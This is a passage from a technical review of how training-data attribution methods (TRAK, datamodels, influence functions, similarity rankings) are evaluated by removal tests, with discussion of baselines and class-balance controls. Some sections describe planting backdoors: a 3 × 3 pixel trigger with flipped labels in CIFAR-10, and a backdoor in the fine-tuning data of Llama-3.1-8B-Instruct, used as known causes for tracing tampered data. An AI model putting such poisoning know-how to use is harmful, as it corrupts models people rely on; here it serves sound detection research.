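The gain is easier to compute because it doesn't involve the rest of the dataset. When the assumed label noise is very high, both scores approach the same quantity, which is proportional to the sum of the squared similarities between the query and each member of R. The method then ranks images by how closely their gradients align with the query's, ignoring the sign of the similarity. With less assumed noise, the scores also depend on overlap among the images already chosen.

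Neither formula uses training labels, so an image that pushes the network towards the right answer can score the same as one that pushes it away from that answer. This matters less in the removal test, because Tailor and colleagues let every method choose only from images with the query's label. They acknowledge that this restriction may have amplified their results.

They tested both scores and a faster approximation of the gain on three tasks, with six removal sizes for each:

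| Task | Network | Queries | Images or sentence pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 100 | 200 to 1,200 |
| Fashion-MNIST (a quarter of the data) | Small fully connected network | 100 | 50 to 300 |
| RTE | BERT | 50 | 20 to 120 |

On Fashion-MNIST, all three versions of the new score flipped substantially more queries than any baseline at every removal size, and the gap widened with more removals. Influence functions came closest. On CIFAR-10, the new scores also led, but TRAK's curve mostly overlapped with theirs. On RTE, influence functions tended to lead at smaller removal sizes, and information loss and gain caught up at larger ones.

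Two choices in the experiment complicate the comparison. Tailor and colleagues tuned the new scores' noise setting on 25 held-out queries by measuring how far the margin changed after removal and retraining. The new methods were therefore partly tuned for the test itself, whereas influence functions used a standard rule for the corresponding setting. The experiment also ran TRAK on a single network, without the averaging that is part of its original design. TRAK still nearly matched the new methods on CIFAR-10, so the full version might well have outperformed them.

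The curves probably also contain false flips, because each outcome depends on a single retrained network and testing stops at the first error. The experimenters did repeat the whole procedure with five seeds. In the earlier example of a query whose expected margin stays at 0.5, training one network per removal size instead of three would raise the chance of a false flip from 72% to 89%. That calculation assumes independent attempts, but here each retraining reused the same initial weights and data order, so the false-flip rate could be much lower. Only the curve for random deletions gives any indication of the rate.

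### Removal curves and planted backdoors

A removal test can show that a set of images mattered, but it cannot check the ranking against a known cause. To create one, Tailor and colleagues stamped a 3 × 3 pattern of black and white pixels in the corner of 50 images from each CIFAR-10 class and changed the labels of those images to the next class. The trained network gave the wrong label almost every time the pattern appeared, and its accuracy on clean images stayed the same. For a stamped test image, the 50 stamped training images from the same original class are known to be responsible.

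The first results column gives the average share of those 50 images that appeared in a method's top 50. The second gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the highest-ranked planted image. A value of 1 means a planted image always ranked first.

| Method | Share of planted images in the top 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Information loss | 1.000 | 0.999 |
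| Feature similarity | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Information gain | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Influence functions | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Random | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Gradient dot product (TracIn with one checkpoint) | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |

TRAK nearly matched the best methods in the CIFAR-10 removal test and was a stronger baseline there than feature similarity. However, its top 50 included fewer than one planted image on average, no better than chance, while feature similarity found almost all of the planted images.

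The formulas suggest why only feature similarity and the two information scores succeeded. The stamped images are easy to fit, so the factor 1 − p(z) in TRAK's score is close to zero for them. Influence functions and the gradient dot product use the gradient of the training loss, which shrinks in the same way. The three successful methods have no such factor.

A low score for one stamped image may correctly estimate the effect of deleting that image alone, because the network can learn the same pattern from the other 49. It doesn't imply that the group is unimportant. Deleting all 50 would presumably remove the backdoor for that class, but the experiment only measured retrieval and didn't test the effect of removing the images.

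The two tests also used different queries. The removal test used ordinary photographs, whose correct labels have broad support in the training data, while the backdoor test used images on which the network's answer depended on an artificial rule. TRAK's results on the two tests are compatible, but a good removal curve for ordinary images does not show that a method can trace a suspicious prediction to tampered data.

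### Finding the largest influences and ranking the rest

TRAK's performance on removals is surprising in view of how crude its approximations are. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* offers a theoretical reason. It compares a training example's influence on a query identical to it with its influence on an unrelated query. With n training examples, and β* for the true parameters of the process that generated the data, the two influences are of order

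identical: ‖β*‖² / n
unrelated: ‖β*‖ / n at most.

The length ‖β*‖ is large in large problems, so the first is many times the second. In both cases, replacing the network with a linear approximation introduces an error as large as the influence itself. This error mixes up the order of examples with similar influence. If each score can be anywhere from half to double the true value, examples with influences of 100 and 120 can easily swap ranks, but examples with influences of 100 and 10 cannot.

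Compression is riskier than linearisation. If the random projection keeps a fraction r of the gradient's dimensions, the score for an identical example shrinks by a factor of r, but the scores for unrelated examples shrink only by √r. The ratio between them falls from ‖β*‖ to √r ‖β*‖, so r must be much larger than 1/‖β*‖² to preserve the gap. In the paper's simulation with 200 parameters, the ratio of the 5th-percentile score for identical examples to the 95th-percentile score for unrelated ones was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.49 after linearisation. It fell to 1.11 with half of the dimensions, 0.89 with a quarter and 0.42 with a tenth; a ratio below 1 means that the two groups overlap.

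A scrambled order affects a removal test less than it affects a rank correlation, because the result of deleting the top 100 examples depends only on which examples are in the list. However, the theory is most relevant to short lists. Few CIFAR-10 photographs have an exact copy in the training set, and the influence of a merely similar image shrinks in proportion to its correlation with the query. Among thousands of horse photographs, there may be no gap in influence between the 900th and the 1,100th for TRAK to preserve.

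The main proofs also cover only single deletions and models with fewer parameters than training examples. The networks in removal tests have far more parameters than training examples. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* uses a ResNet-9 with 4.8 million parameters. The 4,096 dimensions that Tailor and colleagues gave TRAK would be less than 0.1% of the gradient's dimensions in a network of that size. TRAK's strong CIFAR-10 curve suggests that real networks tolerate more compression than the small simulation did.

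When the original network is unavailable, scores have to come from a different one. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* computed TRAK scores on substitute networks and used LDS to compare them with the behaviour of a ResNet-9 that distinguishes cats from dogs. The LDS was 0.32 for a second ResNet-9, 0.28 for a version with a quarter of the parameters, and only 0.10 for a ResNet-18, which is larger and arranged differently. Removal effects may transfer better between networks. Ilyas and colleagues deleted the images their rankings had selected for a ResNet-9, then retrained a ResNet-18. Datamodels still predicted the changes in margin, though less accurately. The two experiments used different methods and measures, so they don't show which difference accounts for the better transfer.

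### The CIFAR-10 results side by side

All three removal experiments used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-9, but they differ in how queries were chosen, which images could be deleted and what counted as a flip. In the table, only rows with the same letter are comparable. Where a study presents its results as curves, the last column gives the order of the methods.

| Group | Study | Method | Networks trained to compute scores | Removal budget | Share of queries flipped |
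|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ilyas and colleagues | Datamodels | 300,000 | Under 40 | 20% |
| A | Ilyas and colleagues | Datamodels | 300,000 | Up to 250 | About 50% |
| A | Ilyas and colleagues | Best baseline | 1 | Over 600 | 20% |
| B | Bae and colleagues | SOURCE | 1 (6 checkpoints) | Six sizes | Highest |
| B | Bae and colleagues | TracIn | 1 (6 checkpoints) | Six sizes | Below SOURCE |
| B | Bae and colleagues | TRAK, influence functions, feature similarity | 1 | Six sizes | Below SOURCE |
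| C | Tailor and colleagues | Information loss and gain | 1 | 200 to 1,200 | Highest |
| C | Tailor and colleagues | TRAK | 1 | 200 to 1,200 | Close behind, mostly overlapping |
| C | Tailor and colleagues | Influence functions, gradient dot product, feature similarity | 1 | 200 to 1,200 | Below TRAK |

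## Random and nearest-neighbour removal as baselines

A retrained network can get a query wrong because it had less data overall, because it had fewer examples of the query's class, or because it lost the images that look most like the query. Experimenters measure these effects with uniform random removal, same-class random removal and nearest-neighbour removal, respectively. An attribution method deserves credit only for flipped predictions beyond the number these baselines produce.

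For the horse photograph, with a removal budget of 1,280, uniform random removal deletes 1,280 images from all of CIFAR-10, about 128 of them horses. Same-class random removal deletes 1,280 of the 5,000 horses, about a quarter of the class. Nearest-neighbour removal, if restricted to horses, deletes the 1,280 most similar to the query. If it flips more queries than same-class random removal, the difference comes from which horses it deletes, because both methods delete the same number.

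Uniform random removal is easy to beat. When Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on a random three-quarters of CIFAR-10, leaving out 12,500 images, accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.8%. Deleting 1,280 images at random should therefore flip few queries beyond those that a change of seed would flip, so the resulting curve mainly measures retraining noise. Ilyas and colleagues and Bae and colleagues both use a stricter control, same-class random removal. For each query, Ilyas and colleagues shuffle the class once and delete images in that order, so the larger sets contain the smaller ones, as they do with a real ranking.

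Nearest-neighbour removal comes in two versions. The feature similarity described earlier uses activations from the network under study, and therefore some of what that network learned. The second version uses features from a separate network, so its ranking shows what similarity can find without any access to the model under study. Singla and colleagues built a baseline of the second kind and compared it with TRAK and datamodels.

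### Ranking images without the trained model

Singla and colleagues took their features from a ResNet-18 that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs with MoCo, a method for training a network without labels. MoCo makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and adjusts the network so that the two copies get similar features and other images get different ones.

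To rank the training images they used an exemplar SVM. A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible gap. Here the query is the only member of one group, and the other group is every training image with the query's label. Write φ for the MoCo features. In its standard form, the fit chooses weights w and an offset b to

minimise ½‖w‖² + C [ h(w·φ(q) + b) + Σ h(−w·φ(z) − b) ], with h(t) = max(0, 1 − t).

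The sum runs over the training images z of the query's class, and C sets the penalty for images on the wrong side of the gap. Each training image's score is w·φ(z), so the images closest to the query's side rank first.

The SVM's ranking differs from a ranking by Euclidean distance because the SVM gives more weight to features that make the query unusual for its class. Suppose the two features are background colour and rearing up. Horses vary widely on the first, and nearly all score close to 0 on the second. The query is at (0.5, 1). Image A, at (0.5, 0.6), is 0.40 away from it, and image B, at (0, 0.9), is 0.51 away, so Euclidean distance ranks A first. The SVM ranks B first because it separates the query from the other horses almost entirely by the second feature.

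Singla and colleagues tested the ranking on 100 CIFAR-10 queries, retraining a ResNet-9 after each deletion:

| Ranking | Networks used for the scores | LDS | Flipped with fewer than 500 removals | Flipped with up to 1,280 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo with exemplar SVM | 1 | 0.08 | 23% | 55% |
| TRAK | 20 | 0.15 | 16% | 28% |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 0.24 | 23% | 31% |
| Datamodels | 300,000 | 0.56 | Highest | Highest |

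The 10,000 networks in the third row do not include another 10,000 used to validate the regression. One network trained without labels did better than a method that used 20,000 labelled training runs in total.

The MoCo ranking's lead over those datamodels came entirely from large removals. With fewer than 500 examples removed, each ranking flipped 23% of the queries. Between 500 and 1,280 removals, the MoCo ranking flipped another 32% and datamodels another 8%.

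In a query-by-query comparison by Singla and colleagues, the MoCo ranking gave a smaller estimated support than datamodels with 50,000 networks for 16% of the queries, and an equal one for 44%. Many of those ties are probably queries that did not flip under either ranking, because 45% did not flip under the MoCo ranking.

The MoCo ranking had the lowest LDS in the table. Similarity does not directly give the signed scores that the LDS needs, so Singla and colleagues scored each training image by the inverse of its Euclidean distance from the query, gave images with a different label a negative sign, and set everything outside the top 5% to zero. This crude score predicts little about models trained on random halves of the data, but it can still identify a set of images whose joint removal changes the model's prediction for the query.

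Another method ranks training examples by gradient cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the loss gradients for the query and a training example and ignores their lengths. Unlike MoCo features, these gradients come from a network trained with labels for the same task. This ranking had a lower curve overall than the MoCo ranking, but it did better below 200 removals. Results for small removals matter most for estimating data support because they identify the predictions that depend on few images. The evidence for this advantage is thin, because the predictions for fewer than 23 of the 100 queries had flipped under the MoCo ranking by 200 removals.

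### ImageNet and a different network

For ImageNet, Singla and colleagues used a ResNet-50 that others had trained with MoCo. They tested 30 queries with a budget of 1,000, retraining a ResNet-18 that reaches 67% accuracy on the full data. Four queries flipped with fewer than 16 removals, and 16 queries flipped with fewer than 130. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 images, so 130 is about a tenth of a class, the same share as 500 images of a CIFAR-10 class.

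TRAK's estimates were much looser, but it used only one or four networks. Four networks required 160 GB of storage, more than the dataset itself, and Singla and colleagues say that TRAK tends to work well only with more than a dozen. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the resources TRAK needs than about how good its ranking could be. Because only one network was retrained per step, some of the flips are probably noise, though the TRAK rankings went through the same procedure and their curves stayed lower.

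A ranking made without the model should also lose less of its effectiveness when the model changes. To check this, Singla and colleagues computed TRAK and datamodel scores on ResNet-9 networks as before, deleted the selected images, and retrained a MobileNetV2, a compact network with a different design. TRAK with 100 networks and datamodels with 50,000 became much less effective and fell below the MoCo ranking. Datamodels with 300,000 networks also became less effective but still outperformed the MoCo ranking.

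Datamodels also kept most of their predictive power when Ilyas and colleagues transferred them from ResNet-9 to ResNet-18. Apparently, some training images support a prediction in many networks, while others matter only for a particular architecture. A similarity ranking can find only images that matter across networks, and it misses some of those, since datamodels kept some of their lead on MobileNetV2.

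### Why similarity had looked weak before

Ilyas and colleagues had tested nearest neighbours too, with much worse results. They measured Euclidean distance between last-layer activations of a ResNet-9 trained with labels. Cosine and Mahalanobis distance gave similar results, so the choice among standard distances was not the problem. (The plain dot product did poorly because it does not correct for the length of the activation vectors.)

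Singla and colleagues attributed much of the difference to how the feature network was trained. With the same ResNet-9 architecture and the same Euclidean distance, MoCo features gave smaller removal sets than supervised features. Replacing Euclidean distance with the exemplar SVM improved the results further for every set of features they tried. Moving from ResNet-9 to ResNet-18 also improved them.

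The training objectives may explain this difference. A network trained with labels needs only to separate horses from the other nine classes. By the last layer it can discard pose, background and colour, which leaves thousands of horses with nearly the same features and little basis for ranking them. MoCo has to distinguish every image from every other, so its features keep those details. This would also explain why averaging over 1,000 networks did not help Ilyas and colleagues, since averaging cannot restore information that all the networks discard.

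Other feature extractors gave further clues:

- SimCLR and BYOL, two other methods of training without labels, also beat supervised features on CIFAR-10. DINO, a third, did not.
- DINO and a later version of MoCo performed very well when the features came from vision transformers trained on ImageNet. DINO's poor result on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect how well it trains on a small set of tiny images.
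- DreamSim, which other researchers tuned to match human judgements of which images look alike, did no better than the MoCo ranking.

Most surprisingly, removing CIFAR-10 images selected using ImageNet features changed a ResNet-9's predictions, even though those features came from a different architecture, dataset and training objective.

### Whether every method had the same class filter

Singla and colleagues rank only training images with the query's label, and they call this filter critical to their method. It is unclear whether they also applied it to TRAK and datamodels. They describe the filter as part of their own method, but they also write that, "unlike other methods considered", gradient cosine similarity ran without one, because that measure already favours the query's class. The "other methods" could be all the methods in the paper or only the other similarity measures.

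The code for *Simple Efficient Data Attribution* (Singla, 2023) does not show whether the TRAK and datamodels rankings were also filtered by class. One script builds the similarity rankings with the class filter switched on. A separate script runs the removal test. It loads a finished list of top-ranked images for the selected method and removes the images on it without checking their labels. Any class filter on TRAK or datamodels must therefore have been applied earlier, when the lists were made.

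If those lists were not filtered by class, the lead of 55% over 28% and 31% reflects two advantages, better features and the removal of examples only from the query's class. The second would matter most when many examples are removed. At 1,280 removals, a filtered ranking deletes a quarter of the class, whereas some of the examples an unfiltered ranking deletes come from other classes. The MoCo ranking gained its lead over datamodels in this range, so the headline comparison would be weaker evidence than it appears. This objection does not apply if all the lists were filtered.

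Several findings hold whatever the filter's effect. The comparisons between MoCo and supervised features applied the filter to both. Gradient cosine similarity performed best below 200 removals without a filter, so the filter cannot explain its success. Datamodels with 300,000 networks outperformed the MoCo ranking regardless of the filtering rules.

A fair comparison filters every ranking or none. Tailor and colleagues filtered every ranking, partly because some methods favour the query's class more than others do, while Bae and colleagues filtered none. Feature similarity trailed the leading methods in both experiments, but both used features from the supervised network under study, so neither shows how MoCo features would perform if all rankings were treated the same way.

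### Two readings of the result

Singla and colleagues conclude that visually similar training images have the most effect on a prediction. Evidence from datamodels supports this, because the training images with the largest positive weights for a query generally look like it, even though the regression uses no pixels. Ilyas and colleagues showed annotators each CIFAR-10 test image with its ten top-weighted training images. For about 10% of the test images, most annotators judged that at least one of the ten came from the same scene as the test image.

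The other reading is that any method may do well on this test if it removes a coherent neighbourhood around the query, even if it ranks the examples within that neighbourhood poorly. Suppose 600 training images of horses in a similar pose each contribute a little to the prediction, and each can partly replace the others. A method that removes all 600 will flip the prediction even if it doesn't rank the most influential ones first. In that case, we would expect the MoCo ranking to have a low LDS, as it does.

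An experiment with untrained networks makes this reading more plausible. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* ran the removal test on a small network with 500 training images, using four attribution methods. It computed the scores once from the trained network and once from a network with random initial weights. Every ranking beat random removal, including those from the untrained network.

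The mathematics of gradients suggests how this could happen. For the weights of the last layer, the dot product of the loss gradients for q and z is

( a(q) · a(z) ) × ( e(q) · e(z) ),

where a is the vector of last-hidden-layer activations, and e is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Suppose an untrained ten-class network gives every class a probability of 0.1. The second factor is then 0.9 if q and z have the same label and −0.1 if they don't. This score amounts to nearest-neighbour removal with a class filter built in, using whatever similarity survives in random features. The same factor helps explain why gradient cosine similarity favours the query's class without a filter. It also means that a method can beat uniform random removal through labels alone, so same-class random removal is the more informative comparison for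 scores like these.

If retrained networks reliably misclassify a query after its neighbourhood is removed, the prediction depended on that neighbourhood, but it is doubtful whether the flip is evidence about the individual scores. An experimenter could test this by deleting 100 random images from each query's 1,280 nearest neighbours, retraining, and comparing the number of flipped predictions with the number after deleting a method's top 100. If the numbers were equal, the method's ranking would have added nothing to the choice of neighbourhood.

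Similarity does not fully explain influence. In an example from Singla and colleagues, the images MoCo ranks highest resemble the query more closely than those chosen by datamodels. However, removing the images chosen by datamodels with 300,000 networks flips more queries. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) also distinguishes visual similarity from influence for image generators, although it found that the two are related. It used generated images whose influential training images were known in advance, and standard image features retrieved those training images well above chance. The paper then tuned the features on known cases.

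### Harmful examples and the training process

Bae and colleagues object that similarity has no connection to the counterfactual effect of removal and does not distinguish harmful examples from helpful ones. For example, a photograph of a deer standing like the horse in the query is similar to the query but may push the network towards the wrong answer, in which case removing the deer would raise the margin. Ilyas and colleagues left representation distance out of their test of removing images with negative predicted effects because it offers no obvious way to identify such images.

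Labels can partly indicate whether a similar training image helps or hurts classification of the query. Most of the images with the most negative datamodel weights look similar to the query but belong to other classes. This gives some empirical support to the rule Singla and colleagues used for the LDS, which assigns a positive sign to images with the query's label and a negative sign to the rest. But the rule gives the wrong sign to images from the query's class that make it harder to classify, and to images from other classes that help.

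This weakness barely lowers a method's score on a removal test, because the test deletes only the images that the method ranks as most helpful. A class filter keeps most of the similar but harmful images out of that ranking. The weakness lowers the LDS more, because random subsets include harmful images as often as helpful ones.

The lack of connection to training is harder to fix. A similarity ranking from a separate network stays the same whether the model trained for one epoch or twenty-four, and whether it saw an image at the beginning or the end. In the two-stage RotatedMNIST experiment, for example, similarity to the query would not show which early digits still mattered after the second stage. Similarity scores also don't predict how far the margin will fall, so retraining can show that the chosen set mattered but not that a score was too high or too low.

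### Results from 2025 and 2026

Results on language models are mixed. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, tested whether methods could trace false facts planted in the training data, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". The experimenters deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, retrained the model, and measured how often it still gave the false answer. Attribution methods reduced that rate more than the simpler baselines. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 result at small budgets, where gradients from the trained network were more useful than similarity computed with a separate one.

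Li and colleagues obtained a less stable result when they planted a backdoor in the fine-tuning data of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured how well each ranking separated the planted examples from the rest, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Random ordering scored 0.105, where a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Ranking | Mean over three training seeds | Spread between seeds |
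|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, answer logit | 0.260 | 0.039 |
| Feature similarity | 0.258 | 0.235 |
| Random | 0.105 | 0.006 |
| Gradient similarity, response loss | 0.095 | 0.004 |

Feature similarity matched the best gradient ranking on average, but its spread across seeds was almost as large as its mean, so a test with a single seed could have made it look either excellent or useless. Gradient similarity varied much less, but it did no better than chance when used to attribute the loss on the whole response instead of the logit of the answer.

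Random selection can also be hard to beat when the top-ranked examples are kept instead of removed. Tailor and colleagues trained only on the CIFAR-10 images ranked highest for a group of 500 queries. With 500 training images, random selection gave 30.8% accuracy on other test images, compared with 23.2% for influence functions and 15.7% for TRAK. Only information gain and its faster approximation beat random selection at most training-set sizes, and information gain reached 35.3% at 500 images. Much of the other methods' shortfall came from selecting too many images from some classes and too few from others. They improved substantially with equal numbers from each class but still trailed information gain.

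## Class balance: flips caused by thinning out the correct class

The 1,280 training images that a method ranks highest for the horse photograph may all be horses. Removing them leaves fewer images like the query in the training set, but it also leaves fewer horses of any kind, which makes the retrained network less likely to predict "horse" when an image is ambiguous. If the prediction flips for the second reason, removing almost any 1,280 horses would have flipped it, so the flip isn't evidence that the method ranked the images well.

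A flip caused by making the correct class rarer still counts towards data support, which depends only on whether the retrained models misclassify the query. The removed set therefore gives a valid upper bound. Such flips become a problem when experimenters use them to judge a ranking, or to compare a method that selects only examples from the query's class with one that doesn't.

### How far a rarer class moves the margin

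Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect for an ideal classifier, whose logits equal the true log probabilities. Its margin for the correct class c over the runner-up j is

margin = log [ p(x | c) / p(x | j) ] + log [ p(c) / p(j) ].

The first term compares how typical the image x is of each class, and the second compares how common the classes are. Deleting k of a class's n training images at random changes the second term by log(1 − k/n) but doesn't change the first, provided the classifier can still learn what the class looks like.

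In CIFAR-10, deleting 1,280 of the 5,000 horse images removes 25.6% of the class and shifts the margin by log(0.744), or −0.30. The horse photograph's margin would fall from 1.3 to 1.0, and the odds of "horse" against "deer" would fall from 3.7:1 to 2.7:1. Deleting 40 images shifts the margin by −0.008, which is too small to flip any query that isn't already on the boundary.

The same number of deletions matters more in a small dataset. RTE has about 2,500 training pairs, split almost evenly between two labels, so deleting 40 pairs that share a label shifts the margin four times as far as deleting 40 horse images.

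| Dataset | Examples per class | Removed from one class | Share of class | Shift in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 40 | 0.8% | −0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 250 | 5% | −0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1,280 | 25.6% | −0.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST (a quarter of the data) | 1,500 | 300 | 20% | −0.22 |
| RTE | About 1,250 | 40 | 3.2% | −0.03 |
| RTE | About 1,250 | 120 | 9.6% | −0.10 |
| ImageNet | About 1,300 | 1,000 | 77% | −1.47 |

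The ImageNet row shows the largest budget that Singla and colleagues used, which removes most of the class. However, 16 of their 30 queries flipped with fewer than 130 removals, where the shift is between 0 and −0.11. Class rarity could explain only the flips that took more removals.

For CIFAR-10, even the shift of −0.30 is small compared with the margin of a confident prediction. Singla and colleagues trained with label smoothing of 0.1, which sets the target probability at 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. A network that matches these targets has a margin of log(91), or 4.5, which is fifteen times the size of the shift. Thinning the class should therefore mainly flip predictions that were already uncertain. This calculation is only a guide, because real networks may respond to class frequency more or less strongly than Bayes' rule implies, and they also learn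 less about horses from 3,720 images than from 5,000.

### Methods that rank the query's class first

How much thinning helps a method depends on how many of its top-ranked examples share the query's label. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) trained logistic regressions and neural networks on six datasets of images, text and tables. They checked whether the single highest-ranked training example belonged to the class that the model predicted for the test example.

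| Method | Top example has the predicted class |
|---|---|
| Gradient cosine similarity | 99.6% |
| Feature similarity (cosine, last hidden layer) | 88.8% |
| Gradient dot product | 70.1% |
| Influence functions | 37.2% |

The near-perfect score of gradient cosine similarity comes largely from the residuals in the last-layer gradients. An example's residual is its vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct label. Only that entry can be negative, so the residuals of two examples with the same label never have a negative cosine.

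Suppose the network gives the query probabilities of 0.7 for horse, 0.2 for deer and 0.1 for dog, so its residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training horse with residual (−0.1, 0.02, 0.08) has a cosine of 0.87 with it, and a training deer with residual (0.1, −0.15, 0.05) has a cosine of −0.79. The residuals hold little information about differences within a class. When Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes into two large ones, the residual cosine alone did no better than chance at finding an example from the query's original class, while the full gradient cosine succeeded 75% of the time.

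Influence functions do not divide by gradient length, so a few training examples with very long gradients can outrank everything else. An image whose gradient has a length of 20 and a cosine of 0.05 with the query's gradient scores 1.0, ahead of a close match with a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.9. Hanawa and colleagues found that such images were rare but ranked at the top for many queries, whatever the class.

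These figures cover only the top example, and a list of several hundred may have a different mix. They also come from a test of whether explanations seem plausible to users, so a high score does not mean that deleting the chosen examples would change the prediction. But they do suggest that a comparison without a class filter can be uneven. Suppose one method's top 1,280 images are all horses, and another's are 768 horses and 512 deer. The first deletion shifts the ideal margin between horse and deer by −0.30. The second makes both classes rarer, and the shift is

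log(4,232 / 5,000) − log(4,488 / 5,000) ≈ −0.06.

The first method has an advantage of 0.24 before anyone asks whether it chose the right horses.

### How much thinning explains in the experiments

Singla and colleagues tested their class filter by running a similarity ranking with and without it. Choosing only from the query's class flipped more CIFAR-10 queries than choosing from all training images. Both versions flipped well below the 55% of queries that their final ranking flipped, so this comparison probably used weaker features. The filter's effect on the final ranking could therefore be larger or smaller.

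The filter could have helped in two ways. It restricts every deletion to the query's class, which thins that class, and it spares lookalikes from other classes. The second effect can be large even when the first is negligible. Suppose 200 horses and 60 deer in the training set resemble the query, and an ideal classifier judges by that ratio. Without the filter, the top 100 might include 70 of these horses and 30 of the deer. Deleting them leaves 130 to 30, which raises the margin by 0.26. With the filter, all 100 deletions are horses, which lowers the margin by 0.69. Only 0.02 of that fall is due to horses being rarer overall. At small budgets, any benefit from the filter must therefore come almost entirely from sparing lookalikes from other classes. At 1,280 removals both effects could matter, and the two curves don't show how much each contributes.

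Thinning cannot account for the size of the gap Ilyas and colleagues found between datamodels and randomly removing examples from the same class. Random removal, like their other baselines, took more than 600 deletions to flip 20% of the queries, whereas datamodels took fewer than 40.

In the experiment by Bae and colleagues, only the random baseline was restricted to removing examples from the query's class. At any given budget, it therefore removes at least as many examples from that class as the attribution methods do. If a method flips more queries than this baseline, thinning out the class can't fully explain the difference.

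Tailor and colleagues applied the same-class restriction to every method, so their CIFAR-10 budgets remove between 4% and 24% of the class, which gives an ideal shift of −0.04 to −0.27. The shift is the same for every method at a given budget, so it cannot by itself put one ranking ahead of another, but it can widen the gap in flips. For example, if two rankings would lower a query's margin to 0.2 and 0.8 without thinning, a further shift of −0.27 flips the query only for the first.

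Tailor and colleagues warn that the restriction may amplify the measured effect, and this is one way it could. It could also do so by supplying label information. Their information scores ignore labels, as does feature similarity, so the restriction probably helped these methods more than it helped TRAK or influence functions, which already use labels.

### Class quotas in small training sets

Class composition can matter far more when the training set is small and very uneven. When Tailor and colleagues trained on only the top-ranked images, they averaged each image's scores over 500 queries for each baseline method and kept the 100 to 5,000 images with the highest averages. This rule doesn't keep the classes balanced. A balanced set of 500 images has 50 from each class. If a method chose 150 from one class and 5 from another, the ideal margin between the two would shift by log(30), or 3.4,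 more than ten times the shift from deleting 1,280 horse images.

Equal class quotas improved the baseline methods' accuracy, and the strongest of them then often outperformed information loss. Random selection produces nearly even classes without a quota, so part of its lead over the baselines had come from class balance, not better images.

A per-class quota is less suitable for choosing which images to remove. With a budget of 1,280, it would delete 128 images from each class. Under a similarity ranking, the 128 deer removed would be those that look most like the query, and removing them would tend to raise the margin.

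### Controls for class composition

Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 training horses resemble the query, and a method deletes 1,280 of them. For an ideal classifier that compares the number of similar horses with the number of similar deer, the margin falls by log(2,000/720), or about 1.0. Deleting 1,280 horses at random would lower it by 0.3, so the choice of horses accounts for the other 0.7. The controls below vary in how accurately they recover that 0.7.

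| Experiment | Change in ideal margin |
|---|---|
| Delete the 1,280 chosen horses | −1.0 |
| Delete 1,280 random horses instead | −0.3 |
| Delete the chosen horses and 1,280 random images from every other class | −0.7 |
| Delete the chosen horses and add 1,280 new ones | −0.5 |
| Delete the chosen horses and give the remaining ones more weight | −0.7 |

**Same-class random removal** measures the effect of thinning directly and leaves the main experiment unchanged. However, subtracting its flips from a method's flips does not remove that effect. For example, a query with a margin of 0.9 flips when the chosen horses are removed but not when random horses are. The subtraction attributes this flip entirely to the ranking, even though the choice of horses lowers the margin by only 0.7, which would not have flipped the query on its own. Comparing average margins avoids this error. If a method's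 list contains several classes, the random set should contain the same number of examples from each.

A same-class filter makes every method thin the correct class equally, but it doesn't prevent the thinning. It also excludes influential examples from other classes. For example, deer photographs may help a network recognise a horse by teaching it that antlers indicate a deer. Excluding such examples can make the estimated support larger than necessary. The filter also improves a poor ranking by discarding irrelevant images from other classes.

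When a prediction is wrong, it matters greatly whether the filter uses the query's true label or the predicted one. In the backdoor experiment by Tailor and colleagues, the planted images carried the label of the next class, so filtering by the query's true class would have excluded all of them. Random selection recovered 1.1% of the planted images, close to the 1% expected when drawing 50 images from a class of 5,000. Drawing from the whole training set would have recovered 0.1%. Tailor and colleagues therefore appear to have filtered by the label the backdoor produces.

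**Equal removal from every class** keeps the classes in proportion and isolates the effect of losing the chosen horses. But it deletes 12,800 images, a quarter of CIFAR-10, and with a fixed number of epochs it also cuts a quarter of the training steps. The right comparison is a network trained without 1,280 random images from every class. Removing 1,000 images per class from ImageNet would leave little of the dataset.

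**Replacement with new images of the same class** preserves the class sizes and the length of training, but the new horse images can affect the query in the same way as the removed ones. If 40% of them resemble the query, they replace 512 of the 1,280 removed lookalikes, so the margin in the table falls by only 0.5. Choosing replacements that don't resemble the query would avoid this, but the result would then depend on a similarity measure. The experimenter also needs spare images, and CIFAR-10's test set has only 1,000 per class, so some would have to come from the training set.

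**Reweighting the loss** needs no new data. Multiplying the loss on each remaining horse by 5,000/3,720, or 1.34, restores the class's total weight. This works for the ideal classifier, but a network that already fits almost every training image has gradients near zero on the remaining horses, so multiplying them by 1.34 changes little. Reweighting also gives unusual horses more influence.

The same correction can be made with less compute by adding 0.30 to the "horse" logit after retraining and counting how many flips remain. Experimenters who have saved the logits could apply it to old results without training another network. This method assumes that the network responds to class frequency as Bayes' rule predicts. Removing random examples of the same class can test that assumption. If it holds, adding 0.30 after deleting 1,280 random horse images and retraining should return the average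 margin to roughly its original value.

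## Convex models: predicting the removal set and then checking it

Regularised logistic regression avoids the retraining noise that complicates removal tests on neural networks. It penalises the squared size of the parameters, which makes the training loss strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has exactly one minimum. If the optimiser converges, any starting point and batch order lead to the same model, so retraining once is enough to show whether removing a set of examples flips a prediction.

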